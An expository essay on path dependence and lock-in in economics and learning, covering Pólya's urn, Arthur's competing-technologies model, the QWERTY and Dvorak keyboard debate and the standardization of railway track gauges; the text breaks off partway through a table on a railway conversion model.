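# Path dependence and lock-in: how early standards, conventions and beliefs constrain later ones

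## What path dependence and lock-in mean

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it takes too much money or effort, because others would have to leave too, or because it keeps people from learning about the alternatives. Economists developed both ideas in the 1980s, largely to explain why some technical standards outlast the reasons for adopting them. Political scientists and historians have since applied them to laws and institutions. Similar questions arise about people and artificial neural networks, because what they learn first affects what they learn next.

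The economic historian Paul David did most to popularize the term "path dependence". David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of changes path dependent when remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on where it ends. David (2000) tightened this rather loose definition in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*. Under the later definition, the effects of a path-dependent process's history never wear off, so the probabilities of its long-run outcomes keep changing with what has happened so far. For example, the first bounce of a marble dropped onto an egg tray may decide which cup it ends up in, whereas a marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it lands.

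David uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a set of states it will not leave without an outside push, like a marble that has rolled into one of several cups on a tray. Those states may be the best available. Other writers use the term only for bad outcomes. David's neutral sense is more useful because it leaves open whether anyone would be better off with a different outcome.

Mere persistence is different, because it ends when the old equipment wears out. Suppose a factory's old machine costs 7 per unit of output to run, and a modern one would cost 9 per unit including its purchase price. The owner sensibly keeps the old machine until it wears out, then buys the modern one, and the earlier choice has no further effect. The economic historian Puffert, in a survey of the subject, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, limited by the service life of the equipment.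 George Stephenson's railway gauge, by contrast, is still in use even though all the track and wheels of his day have gone.

### An urn that makes its own history

The simplest model of a self-reinforcing process is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball without looking, put it back, add another of the same colour, and repeat this indefinitely. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

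Over many draws the share of red balls settles down, and before the first draw every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the urn holds 9 reds and 3 blacks, and the long-run share follows a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3. Its mean is 9/12, or 0.75, and its standard deviation is the square root of (9 × 3)/(12² × 13), or about 0.12. Red will probably keep its majority, though a final share of 0.6 would not be very surprising. After 80 reds in 100 draws, the mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation only 0.04. Each further draw now makes little difference. Getting red instead of black on the 101st draw raises the expected final share by about one percentage point, whereas on the first draw it raises it from 1/3 to 2/3.

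Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the urn, the textbook example of path dependence, is not path dependent by the strict definition, because its future depends on how many balls of each colour have come up and not on their order. Three reds followed by a black leave the urn with the same contents as a black followed by three reds, and the two sequences are equally probable (1 in 20 each). An early red ball has more influence than a later one only because more draws follow it. Page calls such a process "phat" dependent, an anagram of "path", and illustrates the difference with jurors who announce their opinions in turn. If each juror only counts the votes so far, the order of those votes doesn't matter and the process is phat dependent. If jurors also care who spoke first, order matters and the process is path dependent.

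### A queue of buyers

Order in the strict sense does matter in a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, and a long queue of buyers who must each choose one and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Both technologies have increasing returns, which means that each becomes more attractive the more people have already chosen it. Puffert reproduces a numerical version, which comes to this:

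| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier A buyer | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier B buyer |
| Buyer who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier A buyer | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier B buyer |

In a model where buyers choose between products A and B, each buyer gains 2 from choosing the product they prefer and 0.1 for each earlier buyer of the product they choose. A lead of 20 buyers therefore exactly offsets a buyer's preference. Once A leads by 21, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone after that picks A and its lead keeps growing.

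Until then the lead follows a random walk, rising by one when an A-lover arrives and falling by one when a B-lover does, with each equally likely. The walk stops at +21 or −21. By a standard result, this takes an average of 21 × 21, or 441, purchases. Half of all runs finish within about 330 purchases, while one in ten takes more than 900. From a lead of x, A wins with probability (21 + x)/42, so if the first seven buyers all like A, its chance of winning is two in three. Stronger increasing returns shorten the wait. If each earlier buyer were worth 0.2, the walk would stop at a lead of 11 for either side, after an average of 121 purchases.

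Suppose 21 buyers prefer technology A, 21 prefer technology B, and only their order of arrival varies. If everyone who prefers one technology arrives first, all 42 buy that technology. If the two groups alternate, each technology gets 21 buyers and neither is locked in. An observer who knew everyone's tastes and every payoff still could not predict which technology would win without knowing the order of arrival. Arthur calls such facts "small events", meaning events outside the observer's knowledge.

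The result depends on returns that keep increasing. With diminishing returns, an option gets worse as it becomes more popular, so the leader loses customers and the market drifts back towards an even split, whatever happened early on. Arthur also acknowledges that both technologies may survive if the benefits of popularity eventually level off.

Page shows that increasing returns and path dependence are different things, though many writers equate them. In one of his urns, drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red, while drawing green adds a brown and drawing brown adds a green. No draw makes its own colour more likely, yet the red-maroon family as a whole behaves like red in Pólya's urn, and its share depends on the earlier draws. In another urn both colours reinforce themselves, but brown does so much more strongly and always comes to dominate.

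### Why a lead holds

Arthur's model assumes that an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, and that adopters can't switch later. David's 1985 paper names three conditions under which something similar happens in practice. First, the parts of a system are interrelated, so a new part has to fit the old ones. A typewriter's keyboard, for example, has to match the layout that typists have memorized. Second, there are increasing returns, meaning that the benefits of using a system grow as more people use it. Third, investments are hard to reverse. People can't recover the months they spent learning a skill, for example.

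Puffert explains how these work together. Investments that are hard to reverse create switching costs, the money, time or skill that people lose when they move from one option to another. Interrelated parts and increasing returns make gradual change impractical. They also make rapid change expensive, because many people have to act at once. Shalizi, in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), similarly distinguishes the cost of getting and learning something new from what people lose by leaving a network of other users. That loss can keep people from switching even when retraining is free. Suppose 100 people who all prefer B have ended up with A, and each one's payoff depends on how many people currently use the same option. On Arthur's numbers, each gets 18. If they all moved to B, each would get 20, but anyone who moved alone would get about 10. This is a coordination problem, in which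 each person wants to do what the others do.

### Whether the outcome is worse

Nothing in the model with two tastes makes the result inefficient. Whichever technology wins, about half the buyers would have liked the other. Arthur gave a separate set of payoffs to show that a market can also settle on something worse for everybody. Here all the buyers are alike:

| Earlier buyers of the same option | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
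|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The next compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A. Nobody ever buys B, although after 30 purchases it would have given newcomers a higher payoff than A. Over 100 buyers, A yields 1,495 in total, while B would have yielded 1,885. In a small market A is still the right choice, because B's total would not catch up with A's until the 61st buyer.

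The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis built their criticism of the whole literature on this example. In a footnote to *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they observe that it is not path dependent, since A wins whatever order the buyers come in. The example therefore shows lock-in without path dependence. Their main objection is that informed buyers or an owner of B could prevent the lock-in. If payoffs depend on how many people eventually join, buyers who know the table and expect a large market will all pick B at once. If payoffs depend only on earlier purchases, someone who owns B can pay people to go first. The first buyer needs 6 to be indifferent between the two, the next 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, for a total of 63. After that, B's payoff is at least as high as that of an untried A. Spending 63 to secure a gain of 390 is worthwhile for an owner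 who can recover the money later through higher prices.

So, they argue, people have run together claims of very different strength. Their paper separates three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. Someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. Buyers who pick A before anyone has discovered how good B will become are in this position.
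- In the third degree, a better outcome is, or was, both known and attainable at a cost below the gain, and people still miss it. This is remediable inefficiency.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two kinds of path dependence are very common. They think only the third challenges standard economics, and say that nobody has documented a convincing case of it in a market.

The usual reply is that the foresight they require is mostly missing. Puffert points out that the disputed cases typically involve new and untested products, for which nobody yet knows the figures in the right-hand columns of the table. Lock-in may come before anyone knows what returns the alternatives would have brought. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argues that foresight can even make matters worse, since rational expectations about what later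 buyers will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. David makes the more basic objection that if everyone knows they would gain by moving, even after covering every cost of organising the move, nothing obvious keeps them from doing so. On his view the third degree is close to empty by definition, so its rarity proves little. He adds that the costs of escape should also be counted, because a different early choice might have avoided them.

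Both sides seem to me-too easily to assume the burden lies with the other.

Liebowitz and Margolis reject claims of inefficiency that do not identify a feasible alternative. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, asks why anyone should presume that the present state is close to the best one until proven otherwise. The critics are right that a better outcome on paper does not show that anyone made an avoidable mistake. But their remedy requires an owner who can profit from the better alternative, or buyers who can make a deal, and many things that people get stuck with have neither. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997) partly concede this in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, where they allow that inferior arrangements may well last where no market exists, as with religious and social institutions.

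Path dependence is easier to establish than inefficiency. In his 1999 paper, David sets two conditions for it. First, there must have been several feasible paths, each stable enough that people who took different ones would not soon have reached the same outcome. Second, whatever selected one of the paths must not have been a deliberate choice that gave real weight to the consequences now at issue. This second condition is all he means by "historical accident". The people involved may have had excellent reasons, as long as those reasons had little to do with what later turned out to matter.

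### From markets to a single learner

David ends his 2000 paper by applying the idea to his own profession. He suggests that economists have put years into models without history and resist models with it because of "sunk cost hysteresis" (hysteresis is an effect that outlasts its cause). The remark is partly a joke at his critics' expense, but it raises the question of how path dependence could arise in one person's beliefs, which involve no network of other users and no coordination problem. If an early belief constrains that person's later ones, it has to do so through their own learning.

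An ideal learner would reach the same final belief whatever order the evidence arrived in. Such a learner would follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising degrees of belief. The rule starts from a prior, the degree of belief held before new evidence arrives, and multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, one piece of evidence favours it 4 to 1, and another counts against it 3 to 1. If the favourable evidence comes first, belief rises to 80% and then falls to 57%. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, belief falls to 25% and then rises to 57%. The final odds are 4 to 3 either way, because the order of multiplication does not change the product.

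Pólya's urn has the same property, and the arithmetic is the same as for estimating a coin's bias. Someone who starts by thinking every possible bias equally likely, and then sees 8 heads in 10 tosses, will estimate the bias at 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Unlike the tosses, which only give evidence about a bias the coin already had, the draws determine the urn's final share of each colour.

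Priors still matter to an ideal learner. With prior odds of 1 to 9 instead of even odds, the same two pieces of evidence leave belief at 13%. Enough shared evidence will outweigh this difference in starting point, unless someone began completely certain. An order effect, by contrast, is a difference in final belief or skill that comes only from the order of the same material. When what came first has the greater weight, psychologists call it a primacy effect. A learner who follows Bayes' rule shows neither effect, provided that they get all the evidence, take all of it in, weigh it correctly and remain able to revise. Each of these conditions can fail, so an early belief can have a lasting influence in four ways.

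Lock-in can arise, first, from which evidence a learner seeks. Some feedback is contingent, meaning that learners get it only when they try an option. If a dish turns out well seven times in ten, and diners never reorder something that disappointed them the first time, three in ten will give it up for good and never learn that it is usually good. Diners who wrongly think well of a bad dish will order it again and discover their mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a market version of this by the economist Robin Cowan, in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits, so the technology people neglect may be the better one. Such learners can reason perfectly well from the evidence they have, and a free sample would help them by giving them more.

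People can also fail to notice evidence. Selective attention means concentrating on some features and ignoring the rest, and early success with one feature can lead a learner to stop looking at others. For someone who overlooks the 3-to-1 evidence, its likelihood ratio is 1, so their belief stays at 80%. More evidence of the same kind will not change the belief unless something first draws their attention to it.

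The order of evidence can also matter because of how learners interpret what they notice. Suppose people halve the strength of any evidence that goes against their current opinion. If they see the favourable evidence first, they reach 80%, then treat the 3-to-1 unfavourable evidence as 1.5 to 1 and finish at 73%. If they see the unfavourable evidence first, they fall to 25%, then treat the 4-to-1 favourable evidence as 2 to 1 and finish at 40%. Some discounting is reasonable, since a surprising report is a reason to doubt its source. But a learner who discounted properly would also reassess the earlier reports, and the order would then no longer affect the conclusion.

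The last route is plasticity, the capacity of a brain or an artificial network to change in response to new experience. A learner might start with an estimate of 0.5, then move it halfway towards the first lesson but only a quarter of the way towards the second. The estimate ends at 0.56 if the lessons are 1 and then 0, and at 0.44 if they are 0 and then 1. If the learner moved halfway both times, the estimates would end at 0.38 and 0.63, and the later lesson would have more influence. So when the capacity to change declines fast enough, the first lesson has more influence, even if the learner receives and attends to all the evidence.

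## The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard layout, named after the first six letters of its top row, involves both a market and the habits of individual learners. Since David wrote about it in 1985, economists have argued over it more than any other case of path dependence.

### A machine that jammed

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867, the year James Densmore joined him as promoter and financier. Early in 1871 the keys were still in alphabetical order. Galbraith and Kay (2025) worked through some 600 letters and papers from the partnership for *Hidden in Plain Sight* and concluded that Sholes and Densmore had arrived at the first version of QWERTY by late 1872. On 5 November 1872 Densmore typed a letter to his stepson on the new keyboard and complained that he "had to unlearn as well as learn", though by the end of the letter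 he was getting used to it. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, made a few more changes, and sold the machine for $125.

Each key worked a typebar, a metal strip with a character on its end. The 44 typebars hung in a ring under the paper, and all of them swung up to strike the same central point. If a second bar rose before the first had dropped back, the two could collide. Bars from opposite sides met only at the top, but neighbours started about eight degrees apart and rose along almost the same path. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, tested this repeatedly on an 1896 Remington and confirmed that one bar between two others was enough to keep them from jamming. The typist couldn't see a jam because the paper carriage hid the printing point. As David describes, each new keystroke then printed the stuck letter again, until the typist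 lifted the carriage to look.

With 26 letters and 44 places in the ring, some letters had to hang side by side. The levers took characters from the top two rows of keys, the figures and QWERTYUIOP, alternately to one half of the ring. E and R, which are neighbours on the keyboard and often meet in English words, therefore had a figure hanging between them. The two lower rows went alternately to the other half, and there letters did touch, but in pairs such as F and V or G and B that hardly ever occur together. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, searched the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* for pairs of letters whose typebars were neighbours. He later did the same with Dickens and the slightly different ring of the 1896 machine:

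| Layout | *Life on the Mississippi*, 1873 machine | *A Tale of Two Cities*, 1896 machine |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

In Twain's 145,000 words, QWERTY has one letter pair that risks a jam in every 1,000 words, and half of those pairs come from names such as John or from "neighbor" and "enjoy". The Dvorak layout, which August Dvorak of the University of Washington patented with W. L. Dealey in 1936, has one in about every 60 words. QWERTY was clearly the better layout for the machine it was made for, although these figures count possible jams rather than actual ones, and Dvorak was designing for typewriters that no longer had this ring.

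Many accounts say that Sholes worked from a list of the most common letter pairs and moved the letters in each pair apart. Kay doubts that such a list would have helped much. Scattering the letters at random around the ring of typebars would give a better than even chance of separating a dozen common pairs, and the alphabetical keyboard separated them too. He infers that Sholes followed a different rule, that neighbouring letters on the ring should rarely occur together in words. This would explain why E and I are missing from the otherwise alphabetical run DFGHJKL in the middle row. Nobody has found a document in which Sholes states the rule, so the evidence for it is how well it fits the layout.

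Sholes was trying to stop jams, which wasted time. Another popular story, that he wanted to slow typists down, is wrong. He wrote about speed repeatedly in his letters from 1877 onwards. In one he reckoned that 60 words a minute meant six keystrokes a second, and that losing a twelfth of a second on each would halve the speed. (It would actually leave 40 words a minute.) The letters show that he valued speed, but they are about the mechanism and date from several years after he settled on the layout, so they don't show that he arranged the keys to help typists move their fingers faster.

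### Typists, offices and schools

By 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and inventors were already finding ways to keep typewriters from jamming. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters had no typebars. Their "Ideal" keyboard put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest, and those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

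David starts his explanation with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the beginning. Their courses produced typists who were fast only on QWERTY. Because the skill belonged to the typists, an office that wanted to hire them had good reason to buy a QWERTY machine. Each purchase made QWERTY a safer choice for the next person to learn and the next school to teach, and the schools then trained more QWERTY typists. This resembles Arthur's queue of buyers, except that there are two queues, typists and offices, and each chooses based on what the other has chosen.

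Typewriter makers adapted to the typists because changing layouts was easier for the makers. Once a machine had no typebars to jam, its manufacturer could fit any layout at little expense, while a trained typist faced weeks of relearning. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David dated the lock-in to around the mid-1890s and concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

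### What the Dvorak trials found

David's description of QWERTY as "wrong" assumes that a better layout existed, and he took Dvorak's to be better. Dvorak's layout puts about two-thirds of the letters typed on the home row, against roughly a third for QWERTY, and shares the work more evenly between the hands. These features don't establish that people type faster on it, and the early trials of typing speed were poor.

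In 1944 the US Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at 32 words a minute on QWERTY and averaged 56 on Dvorak after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who began at 29 words a minute, gained 28% from further training on QWERTY. The report claimed that faster work would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of the typists' return to full-time work, a claim David quoted in 1985. Liebowitz and Margolis had great trouble finding a copy of the report, and eventually got one from a Dvorak society in Vermont. They described the report's faults in *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996.

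Dvorak, who held the patent, ran the trial himself as a naval officer. The report does not explain how he chose the typists. Those in the Dvorak group had above-average dexterity but typed far more slowly than such people normally can, so almost any practice might have helped them. The investigators measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three typists had started with a net speed of zero. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Undoing it would raise that gain from 28% to about 50%, still short of the Dvorak group's 75%, but the averaging at the end hid a further amount that cannot now be recovered. These problems make it hard to estimate the effect of the layout itself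 from this trial.

The Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the order. When the government again considered switching in the 1950s, the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, commissioned a new study from Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University. Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then kept training while ten QWERTY typists of matched skill began extra training on their own keyboard, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong reported in 1956 that the Dvorak typists were also less accurate, and he advised the government to give its typists more QWERTY training instead of switching.

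This was a much better experiment, and it tested the choice an employer faces. But it was small, and the comparison in its second half is weakened because the QWERTY typists were new to intensive training and could still make quick early gains, whereas the Dvorak typists had already been drilling for 100 hours. Strong's study is good evidence that retraining was a poor investment and weaker evidence about which layout is faster in the long run. The Navy's typists had needed only 52 hours on average to regain their old speed, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page on MIT's website, perhaps because they had less speed to regain.

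Two later trials had results similar to Strong's. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists had reached at most 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours on Dvorak. Neither trial had a comparison group that practiced on QWERTY for the same number of hours.

Other researchers avoided the retraining problem by calculating how long skilled hands would take on each layout. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher (1981) simulated an expert typist on a computer and found Dvorak 5.4% faster than QWERTY. They also report calculated advantages of 2.6% by Kinkead and as much as 11% by Card, Moran and Newell. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. QWERTY performs better than its reputation suggests because it often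 assigns successive letters to opposite hands, so one hand can get into position while the other is striking. This alternation was probably an accidental result of how Sholes spaced the letters.

### When retraining pays

Suppose a typist spends four hours a day at the keyboard and Dvorak is 5% faster. The same work then takes 1/1.05 of the time, which saves about 11 minutes a day. If retraining takes 100 hours, the typist needs about 525 working days, or roughly two years, to recover those hours. With a gain of 2.3%, it takes over 1,100 days. Someone who types for an hour a day would need about 2,100 days even at 5%.

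These calculations overstate Dvorak's benefit because they assume that the typist is 5% faster as soon as the 100 hours are over. Strong's typists had only just recovered their old speed by then. The calculations also omit any speed the typist would have gained on QWERTY from the same 100 hours of practice.

A beginner, by contrast, has no old speed to recover or habit to unlearn, and must spend the hours on one layout or the other. If the two are equally easy to learn, the 11 minutes a day require no extra practice. Dvorak claimed that his layout was easier, but his studies compared children of different ages in different schools who took different tests. True beginners are also scarce. Norman and Fisher advertised for students who could not type and turned away anyone who managed more than 25 words a minute. Their 12 "non-typists" still typed 67% more on QWERTY than on an alphabetical keyboard,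 because they had picked up some of the layout without learning to type.

### Who taught the typists?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". They criticized the evidence for Dvorak and argued that QWERTY had beaten serious rivals. Popular histories gave great weight to a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, which Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist of the day, won on a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis found many such contests reported in the *New York Times*. Within weeks McGurrin won another at 95.8 words a minute, with the runner-up at 95.2. Early in 1889 a typist on the Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard, reached 129 words a minute blindfolded.

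This refutes the idea that QWERTY won because of one lucky contest. It weakens David's argument less, because that argument depends on what the schools taught. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing teachers. They argued that a maker with a better keyboard could have trained typists and supplied them along with its machines, and they noted that manufacturers still ran placement services for typists in 1923. But that was a generation after the lock-in, and finding jobs for typists is different from teaching them. Settling the question would require knowing how much instruction the makers offered around 1890, compared with independent schools that taught QWERTY, and neither side has produced figures.

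Liebowitz and Margolis also write that converting an old typewriter to a new layout cost only $5 in the 1930s. They infer from this that a better keyboard could have spread easily. David, however, sees cheap conversion as one reason QWERTY won, because it let makers of other keyboards switch to the layout typists knew.

They also argue that employers would not have turned down Dvorak if the gains had been as large as the Navy claimed, because retraining would have paid for itself more than 20 times a year. The economist Deirdre McCloskey similarly asked David why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch. David replied in 1999 that the test is circular, because it assumes that markets correct their failures and then treats the lack of a correction as proof that nothing has failed. He is right that a firm's decision depends on how much of the gain it can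 recover, and that it recovers only part if its typists may leave. But the argument still counts against the Navy's figure, because retraining that paid for itself in ten days would be worthwhile even for typists who left after a year. If the gain was 5%, we can infer very little from an employer's refusal, since a typist might well leave within the two years needed to recover the cost.

### Was it designed to win?

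Galbraith and Kay reject David's story for a different reason, arguing that QWERTY was a deliberate commercial strategy. Sholes's 1878 patent shows the keyboard in a drawing, but its claims cover only the mechanism. Patenting the layout would have meant publishing the rule behind it, which rivals could then have used to design other layouts. In Galbraith and Kay's reading, the partners therefore patented the machine and kept the rule as a trade secret.

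The letters hardly mention the layout, which Galbraith and Kay take as a sign of secrecy. But the letters would look much the same if the partners had thought of the keyboard as one small repair among dozens, and Galbraith and Kay say that it would have been just one more technical fix at the time. The partners were also still discussing changes to the keyboard in 1877, which is a little odd if they already regarded it as their hidden advantage. The case for a secret strategy is therefore mostly inference, although there is a strong case that the layout was carefully designed, because Kay's counts are hard to explain otherwise.

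Even if both are true, they concern how the layout began, while David's argument is about why it stayed. A carefully designed layout can still be a "historical accident" in David's sense, because Sholes was solving a problem with the ring of typebars, a mechanism that most of the industry had abandoned by the early 1900s. In 2011 Kay thought his results strongly supported David and Arthur on path dependence, but by 2025 he was arguing the opposite from much the same counts.

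Galbraith and Kay offer reasons for QWERTY's survival, noting that typebars could still jam on the later machines and that QWERTY alternates hands well. They scored several layouts on how often common groups of letters use both hands, and QWERTY got 15 points to Dvorak's 11. The score covers only 15 groups of letters, with weights they chose themselves, and it ignores how far the fingers travel. The fuller simulations put Dvorak ahead. Galbraith and Kay also observe that although anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software, hardly anyone does. But typists who switch still have to retrain, which was always a bigger obstacle than changing the machine.

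### Path dependent, inferior, remediable

QWERTY's dominance was very probably path dependent. Several layouts were on sale in the 1880s, and teaching and buying reinforced each other until QWERTY became the standard. If touch typing had begun on another keyboard, that one could have become the standard instead. This is not proven, because figures on early instruction are missing. Some of the best supporting evidence comes from Kay's own study of European keyboards. French keyboards have M to the right of L, where Sholes had it in 1873, probably because their designers copied an early Remington before the American layout moved the letter. The French, Italian and German layouts each swap a few letters so that pairs rare in that language sit on neighbouring typebars. Spanish never got such a version, although plain QWERTY suited it badly on the old machines. Kay tentatively suggests that the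 Spanish market looked too small to justify one, and that American exports then made QWERTY the standard there.

QWERTY is probably slightly worse than Dvorak for trained touch typists. Most estimates put Dvorak 2 to 6% ahead, but the trials on real typists are too weak to rule out that the two layouts are equally good. For the many people who type slowly with a few fingers, the layout hardly matters. The comparison also doesn't show whether the market chose badly in the 1890s, because Dvorak's layout did not exist then. The real alternative was something like the Ideal keyboard, which none of these trials tested.

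For people who already type well, QWERTY's inferiority is mostly not remediable, because retraining would take about as much effort as it could save them, or more. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Hossain and Morgan found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product in a laboratory market in 2009. However, nobody in a laboratory session has years of typing habits to give up. Beginners are a possible exception. A computer lets them choose a layout without waiting for anyone else, so the old coordination problem has largely gone. They might save a few minutes a day, but they would be clumsy on other people's keyboards, and no good trial has followed beginners on both layouts for long enough to confirm even that small saving.

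## Railway track gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. Changing it means moving track and refitting locomotives, carriages and wagons, so the switching costs are mainly in equipment, whereas with keyboards they were in typists' skill. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm), which comes from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle in northern England.

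### From coal carts to main lines

George Stephenson gained his early experience on those tramways, which served a small group of mines. According to Puffert, he kept the gauge he knew when he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Many of the first railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America took that line as their model. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks that if they had won it, or if Stephenson had learned his trade at almost any other mine, the world's railways might have a very different gauge today.

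From the late 1830s, locomotive builders struggled to fit more powerful engines into Stephenson's gauge, and some civil engineers expected a broader track to allow more speed, capacity and comfort. Builders in parts of Europe, the Americas, South Asia and Australia therefore chose broad gauges, but better locomotive designs soon removed much of the advantage. By the 1860s some promoters preferred narrow gauges, because narrow-gauge lines can turn more sharply and need fewer bridges and tunnels in rough country. Many railway engineers would still choose a broader gauge than Stephenson's if they could start again, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. Puffert considers the mixture of gauges a much greater source of inefficiency than the narrowness of the standard one.

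### How neighbours came to match

Most early builders expected to serve local traffic and saw little reason to match distant lines. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how each American company's chief engineer picked a gauge. In the 1830s they used four gauges, from 4 feet 8.5 inches to 5 feet, and in the 1840s they added three more, up to 6 feet. But the next company to build in a region usually copied the gauge of the line it would connect with so that trains could run through, even when its engineers preferred another. A region's first gauge therefore spread until it met a different one. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert, 2000) counts nine regions with a common gauge by the 1860s.

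The adoption of railway gauges resembles Arthur's queue of buyers, except that a railway benefits mostly from matching its neighbours' gauge and much less from the total number of users. Several gauges could therefore survive, each secure in its own region. This also makes the evidence for path dependence stronger than it is for QWERTY, because regions with the same technology to choose from started with different gauges, and many kept them for decades.

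As long-distance trade grew, most American railways converted to Stephenson's gauge. It had the most track in every decade, and it was the main gauge in the Northeast and Midwest, where most trade in manufactured and farm goods took place. Elsewhere, different gauges coexisted for longer. Britain's Great Western Railway kept a broad gauge until 1892, and Australia and Argentina still have three regional gauges each. Spain's broad gauge has become more inconvenient as its trade with the rest of Europe has grown, but an estimated cost of $5 billion has prevented conversion. Puffert finds that wherever railways have settled on one gauge, it has been one of the earliest.

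### What a break of gauge cost

A break of gauge is a place where two gauges meet. In the 1850s each break delayed American freight by a full day while labourers moved it from one train to another by hand, with the help of cranes. By the 1870s many railways instead changed the cars' bogies, the frames that carry the wheels. A steam hoist lifted the car, and workers rolled one set of bogies out and another in.

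Changing the bogies took only a few minutes per car, but a whole train could wait much longer. The railways also needed yards full of spare bogies. Cars on mismatched bogies had to travel slowly, damaged the track and could tip over on curves. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific reported direct costs of $32,365 from breaks of gauge in 1884, when its net income was $9,210. In 1885 the cost was $33,355, or 21% of net income. These figures exclude the extra engines and yard crews, and the customers lost to delays.

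### 13,000 miles in two days

By the early 1880s nearly all American railways outside the South used the standard gauge or one close enough to run the same trains. In the South, almost 70% of the track was 5 feet wide. Two lines that linked the region to the Midwest, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors and showed them how to convert. In July 1885 the members of the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that included nearly all the region's major carriers, decided to convert the following year. They agreed on the details in February 1886.

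The Southern railroads chose 4 feet 9 inches, the gauge of the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection to the north. Trains could run on both this gauge and the standard, which was half an inch narrower, and the smaller change made rolling stock cheaper to convert. In the weeks beforehand, the companies began loosening the track and took some of their locomotives and cars out of service to adjust the wheels. They stopped all traffic on the evening of 30 May. Over the next 36 hours, gangs of workers moved along each line, freeing one rail, shifting it three inches inwards and fastening it down again. On 1 June, trains were running straight across the old breaks in gauge. The share of Southern track that standard trains could use rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

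Gross uses the accounts of one large company, the Louisville & Nashville, to estimate that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile. That company spent the equivalent of 37% of its net income for the year. The Cincinnati line spent nearly twice as much per mile, but recovered the money in roughly 19 months by no longer paying the direct costs of its breaks of gauge.

### Why a cartel could do it

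If conversion paid so well, why did most companies wait until 1886? Gross explains this with a model of two railways in a line. The first runs south from the border, and the second continues from where the first ends. Suppose 100 tons a year go to towns on the first railway and 300 tons go on to the second, which splits the costs and revenue of that traffic equally with the first. Each break of gauge costs $1 a ton, converting costs each company $120, and we count one year's savings. With prices and traffic fixed, the gains come to this:

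| | Second railway keeps 5 feet | Second railway converts |
|---|---|---|
| First railway keeps 5 feet | First $0, second $0 | First −$150, second −$270 |
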